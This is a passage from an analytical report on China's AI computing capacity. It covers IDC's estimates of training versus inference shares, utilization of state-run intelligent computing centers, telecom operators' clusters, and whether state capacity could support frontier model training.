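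Both figures are shares of the workload of AI servers in China. IDC doesn't specify whether it divides the servers by number, price or computing power. Its other figures come from tracking server sales, so the shares probably describe what buyers planned to use each year's new servers for, not how all existing servers were used. The shares cover every kind of AI, including face recognition and recommendation. IDC expected generative AI to account for only 29.6% of the money spent on AI servers worldwide in 2025.

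| Year | Inference share, late-2023 edition | Inference share, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58.4% | |
| 2023 | 41.3% | |
| 2024 | 67.7% | 65% |
| 2025 | 68.8% | 67% |
| 2026 | 70.5% | 70% |
| 2027 | 72.6% | 72% |
| 2028 | | 73% |

Inference already had the larger share in 2022. Its share dipped in 2023, when dozens of Chinese companies rushed to train their first large models, and was back at about 65% a year later. IDC expected it to rise by only eight percentage points over the following four years. Comparing only the first and last numbers therefore gives a misleading impression of a long, steady shift toward inference.

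Even the 41.3% was partly a forecast. IDC had data for the first half of 2023, when training's share was 49.4%, and expected the rush to bring it to 58.7% for the full year. A few months earlier, IDC had forecast a training share of 41.5% in 2023 and 39.2% in 2025, according to 浙商证券 (2023), a Chinese brokerage. IDC therefore changed its estimate for 2023 by 17 percentage points, twice the shift it now predicts for 2024 to 2028.

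Spending on training could also rise even as its share falls. IDC expected China's AI server market to grow from $19 billion in 2024 to $55.2 billion in 2028. If IDC's percentages are shares of spending, the amount spent on training servers would more than double, from $6.7 billion to $14.9 billion.

IDC's shares are still a useful check, because they cover the whole market and come from a firm that tracks sales. They suggest about 30% of new AI servers in 2026 are for training of some kind. That includes training by universities, carmakers and companies with small models, so the share for frontier developers must be lower. But some servers sold for inference will generate rollouts and synthetic data, which would raise the share for R&D.

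### Idle chips in inference clusters

IDC also warns in its 2025 edition that demand for inference is hard to predict and that poor scheduling leaves some hardware idle. In an extreme case that Alibaba's engineers measured, 17.7% of the GPUs in the company's marketplace for AI models served only 1.35% of requests (Xiang et al., 2025, *Aegaeon*).

The cause was the large number of models on offer. Each one needs chips with its weights already loaded in case a customer calls it, and many get few calls. Aegaeon lets several models share a chip and can switch between them after any token, without waiting for a long answer to finish. In a trial lasting more than three months, it cut the GPUs needed for dozens of models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213.

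Alibaba couldn't expect savings like that across its whole fleet, because popular models keep their chips much busier. *SageServe* (2025) gives a more typical figure, though not from China. In a replay of a week of real traffic, with over 10 million requests, the paper's system, which forecasts demand and moves models between regions, used 25% fewer GPU-hours.

Subtracting inference from total computing capacity doesn't give a reliable estimate of training, because some chips are idle. At DeepSeek's rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would occupy about 328,000 of the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in China, leaving about 1.5 million. Some of those chips are used for training, and others for recommending videos or analyzing camera footage. Still others are idle until the evening peak or stored in warehouses. Token counts can't show how many chips fall into each group.

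## State data centers and telecom operators

Many of China's idle chips are in intelligent computing centers run by local governments and smaller companies. By June 2026, China had more than 500 intelligent computing centers in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Local governments planned many of them for training AI models. If the centers were used mainly for training, state spending would noticeably raise training's share of China's AI capex.

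### Who pays for the centers

ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* uses figures from the business magazine Caijing to compare three groups of investors in 2024. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were together on course to spend more than 130 billion yuan. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing. Local governments and other state companies committed at least 27.5 billion yuan between January and mid-October.

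The local figure is probably far too low, since it covers only about 30 projects and Huxiu counts 458 tenders for intelligent computing centers that year. Announced totals are probably too high. In the first quarter of 2025 alone, 128 projects had a combined planned investment of more than 430 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). That is more than Alibaba's original three-year budget for AI and cloud, but it may include later phases that nobody will build.

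According to Guo (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, telecom operators have 28% of the AI computing market, public cloud companies 25% and specialist computing firms 22%. If local state companies make up the rest, they have about 25%.

Local officials have targets for a data center's investment, number of racks and peak computing speed, Huxiu reports, while companies care about the price and quality of each hour of computing. An official can therefore meet the targets with a center that has no customers. Some governments have tightened their contracts. Dezhou, a city in Shandong, required the builder of a center worth about 200 million yuan to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue, according to ChinaTalk.

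### The east–west plan

The national "East Data, West Computing" program steers new data centers to eight hubs. Some are in western regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have cheap renewable power and cool weather, and others are near big eastern cities. National policy calls for centralized training and distributed inference, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the news site 观察者网. Training can run far from users, so it suits the west, while inference that needs a fast response should stay close to them, mostly in the east.

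Guo compares each region's share of AI computing capacity in June 2026 with market estimates of its share of demand.

| Region | Share of capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

Western data centers can do a lot of inference, so their third of capacity shouldn't be treated as training capacity. Guo says data can take up to 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai, which is too slow for controlling a vehicle. But chatbot users would hardly notice the delay, because a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer.

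Some of the largest training sites are also in the east. China Telecom trains its models in Shanghai and plans large AI training centers near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

### What the official capacity figures count

Officials measure AI computing capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations per second. The national total includes the hyperscalers' data centers.

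| Date | EFLOPS | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |
| 2024 | 725 | IDC and Inspur |
| June 2025 | 788 | CAICT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |

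The 1,590 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2025 comes from the speech mentioned earlier, which didn't give the numerical precision. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s only if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the same total, also without stating the precision.

Other figures suggest it is 16-bit. CAICT labels its 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as 16-bit. Two months later, the head of the National Data Administration gave almost the same total, 780 EFLOPS, according to China Daily (2025), so the two bodies probably count the same way. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that MIIT said capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026. That implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, so MIIT seems to count the same way too. The estimate of 1.6 million H100s is therefore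 probably right.

Older figures aren't comparable with newer ones. MIIT's 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), would mean capacity grew almost ninefold in six months. IDC and Inspur's estimate for 2024, reported by Gu, was eight times MIIT's figure. MIIT may have switched from measuring 32-bit arithmetic to measuring 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much faster, or started counting more data centers.

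An MIIT official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) put the latest total at 2,592 EFLOPS. That equals about 2.6 million H100s, roughly a million more than at the end of 2025. The increase exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Other Chinese chipmakers and imports could account for some of the difference, but officials may also be counting older machines for the first time.

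MIIT aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2030 and expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over five years. The investment figure includes communications networks, so it isn't an AI budget. The capacity target has no separate figure for training models.

### The building rush and the fall in training demand

Chinese companies rushed to train large models in 2023, while US export controls limited the supply of chips. ChinaTalk cites a planner at one technology company who said the company paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices. Local governments and companies with little AI experience also bought chips, expecting to rent them out for training.

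Many of the intended customers soon stopped training models. China had approved 188 models for public release by October 2024, but only about 10% of their developers were still training, according to figures from the Chinese outlet TMTPost cited by ChinaTalk. Nearly half had moved on to building applications, and more than 30% had made no further progress. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost gives no source for these figures, but they are consistent with IDC's estimates that training's share of AI server workloads peaked in 2023.

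Some of the hardware was unsuitable for large training runs anyway. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes real clusters of 10,000 chips from two kinds that only look like them. In a "fake" cluster, the chips are spread across several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. In a "pseudo" cluster, all the chips are in one building, but groups of them train different models and can't work together on one. Alibaba Cloud competes with these centers for customers, so it has a reason to criticize them, but the technical distinction is sound.

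It also makes official cluster counts harder to interpret. In June 2026, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to TechNode. Because this count covers individual facilities, it excludes clusters spread over several cities, but some of the 52 could still be pseudo clusters.

Most local centers are much smaller. CAICT says centers of around 100 petaflops (0.1 EFLOPS) are enough for inference and for adapting models with up to tens of billions of weights. Such a center is equivalent to about 100 H100s and, at 25% of peak speed, would need about 12 years to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAICT says most Chinese centers now focus on adapting existing models for particular industries. The center in Hangzhou, for example, has served more than 500 local companies and universities and helped develop over 30 industry models.

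### How much the centers are used

Chinese articles often say that 60% or 70% of the country's AI computing is idle. The claim comes from a few estimates that measure different things.

| Period | What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Chip-hours used, as a share of those supplied | 32% | TMTPost |
| 2025 | Chip-hours used, as a share of those supplied | 36.8% | CAICT |
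| 2025 | Average use of chips in intelligent computing centers | about 30% | Inspur's AI research institute |
| Mid-2026 | Work done, as a share of the chips' rated capacity | below 30% | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud |

CAICT's 36.8% is the share of available chip time that customers used. Huxiu reports that CAICT found centers supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion. About 434,000 chips available all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and ChinaTalk counted 4.8 million AI chips in China, so CAICT's data probably cover less than a tenth of the country's chips. The hyperscalers' own busy clusters are probably mostly missing, so Guo and other commentators are wrong to treat 36.8% as the national rate.

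Zhang's figure combines how much of the time chips are in use with how fast they run. According to Huxiu, Zhang estimates that chips carry about half of a full load and run at 60% efficiency while in use, and multiplies the two to get 30%. This understates how busy the centers are. CAICT considers 40–50% of peak speed good for a training cluster, so even an excellent cluster that trained models constantly would score no more than about 50% on a measure like Zhang's.

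Some centers use little of their planned capacity. One western center designed for about 1,000 chips had filled less than half of its racks, and its installed servers were less than 30% used, according to 观察者网. It was using less than 15% of its planned capacity, so most of that capacity sat idle, yet it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. A larger western site had filled under 20% of a new building intended for 100,000 Chinese chips, Huxiu reports. If the owner never buys the rest, it will have spent far less on computing than planned.

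The computing shortage of 2026 seems to have filled the better data centers but left many others idle. Guo says centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full and have already sold the capacity they are adding, while most centers with chips from smaller makers are idle. In 2024, Caijing listed Chinese chips in general among the reasons state-run clusters were idle, so demand for Huawei's chips appears to have risen a lot since then.

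In November 2026, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, an article in the state newspaper 经济日报, reported that some leading AI developers had stopped accepting new subscribers because they were short of computing. It also repeated the 36.8% utilization figure, which is from 2025 and can't show how much the centers have filled up since. CAICT's figure for 2026 would show this better. None of these utilization rates separates training from inference, so a busy center could be doing either or both.

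### China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom

The three state-owned telecom operators are more likely to train large models than the rest of the state sector, because they have money, national networks and clusters of 10,000 chips. In 2024, China Mobile planned to spend 47.5 billion yuan on computing and China Telecom 37 billion, according to ChinaTalk. China Unicom gave no figure. These plans are two years old and don't separate spending on training from spending on inference.

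China Mobile now has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is over six times the capacity Johor had in operation in the first half of the year. Contracted capacity may take years to build, and some of it may go to tenants who bring their own servers.

The operators' published designs cover both training and inference. China Unicom plans one very large center, several regional hubs for training and inference, and many local sites for inference only. China Mobile has large clusters in Hohhot and Harbin and 13 other regional sites in its first phase. The Harbin cluster has a capacity of 6.93 EFLOPS, equal to about 7,000 H100s, and CAICT describes it as the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world.

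All three also sell computing to others. Guo reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130% in the first half of 2026 and that China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95%. Much of this growth probably comes from inference and ordinary rental, but the category is broad. CAICT estimated in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) that the Chinese market for AI computing services was worth 130 billion yuan in 2025. That total includes 50 billion from consumer services such as cloud computers, which are desktops people use over the internet.

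China Mobile and China Telecom also train their own large models. In addition to the 285-billion-weight model described earlier, China Telecom has built a trillion-weight model on Chinese chips in Shanghai. China Mobile trained a 200-billion-weight version of its Jiutian model on 15 trillion tokens, using a cluster of at least 10,000 Chinese chips. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the run took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. If it is a mixture of experts, the run took far fewer operations.

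A cluster like Harbin's, working at 25% of its peak speed, would take about four months to complete the larger version of that run. A state operator can therefore complete a run of this size, but one such run a year would leave the cluster free for eight months. The rest of China Mobile's computing would be available for customers.

### Chip rules and computing vouchers

State-funded centers have less choice of chips than private companies. According to ChinaTalk, by late 2024 the national planning agency had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for those in one of the eight hubs that used Huawei chips. In November 2025, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported a stricter rule that allowed new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Chinese chips already made up 85% of the chips in China Mobile's 2024 computing projects, according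 to some articles.

These rules probably make state centers less attractive for the largest training runs, because most Chinese chips have weaker performance and software. The operators' own models show that such runs are still possible. Because of the rules, a state center full of Ascend chips is better evidence of government policy than of what its owner wants to do with them.

Computing vouchers are better evidence of whom local governments expect to serve. Cities give them to companies or researchers to cover part of their computing bills. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to Lian (2026). Beijing also issues computing vouchers, according to the Beijing government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

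At $2 (about 13.4 yuan) per chip-hour, Hohhot's 50 million yuan in vouchers would pay for 3.7 million chip-hours. If the vouchers covered only half of each bill, they would support about 7.5 million, still fewer than the estimate for pre-training V4-Pro alone. Hohhot's data centers have a capacity of 125 EFLOPS, so the vouchers can subsidize less than 1% of the computing those centers could supply. A program of this size suits small companies that want to adapt or run existing models. MIIT's current campaign to provide cheaper computing to small and medium-sized businesses has the same focus.

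### Scientific supercomputers

China's most famous state computer, LineShine in Shenzhen, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 2026 with a speed of 2.198 EFLOPS. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precise simulations, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. LineShine's score therefore should not be added to AI training capacity, or compared with the official AI total, without adjustment.

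LineShine has 40,960 Huawei-designed CPUs with added circuits for the matrix calculations common in AI. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), it runs 3.6 times as fast on a benchmark that allows lower precision as it does on the 64-bit test, compared with 9 to 11 times for American systems with GPUs. Its speed on the lower-precision benchmark is about 7.9 EFLOPS, similar to the peak 16-bit speed of 8,000 H100s. Its memory bandwidth equals that of about 49,000 H100s, so it might be better at running models than at training them.

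Matsuoka treats LineShine as a public institution's machine, funded by a mission budget rather than token sales. It could probably train a sizable model if its software were good enough, but every month of training would displace the scientific work it was built for. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* also treats supercomputing and AI computing as separate categories.

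### Whether state capacity could train frontier models

The government can draw on more than enough computing power for a training run of the size Chinese developers have published. The Harbin cluster alone could perform the operations in V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months at 25% of its peak speed, or in a little over five months at 10%, which may be more realistic for Chinese chips. Beijing's public AI platform has a single cluster of more than 10 EFLOPS, and its stated purpose includes training trillion-parameter models, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025).

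A run on the scale that ByteDance's researchers attribute to leading foreign labs would be much harder. The earlier example of such a run needed about 24 times as much computing as V4-Pro. To finish it within 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run, a developer would need about 41 EFLOPS of capacity running at 25% of peak speed. That is less than 2% of China's official total but six times the capacity of the Harbin cluster.

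The operators have tested training models across separate data centers. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart and kept more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster, while China Mobile reported 98% for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to CAICT. The report doesn't give the number of chips in either test. Results from a few hundred chips might not hold for tens of thousands, especially if the sites use chips from different makers.

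Officials would also have to take control of the machines. At the end of 2025, a national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the country's AI capacity, according to CCPIT. By mid-2026, the national network had connected about 70% of AI computing resources, Huxiu reports, but connecting a center doesn't necessarily give the government the right to decide what it runs. Asking China Mobile or China Telecom to lend a large cluster to a developer such as DeepSeek would be simpler, but the best clusters are already busy, so paying customers would lose capacity.

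The idle centers would be more useful for other parts of model development. The 2.4 billion chip-hours that CAICT found unused in 2025 were nearly 300 times the estimated total for V4-Pro's pre-training. Most of those chips are probably slower than H800s, and they are too scattered for one large training run, but they could generate rollouts and synthetic data. If a frontier developer rented idle centers for this work, state-funded machines that now look like poor inference capacity would become part of its R&D compute.
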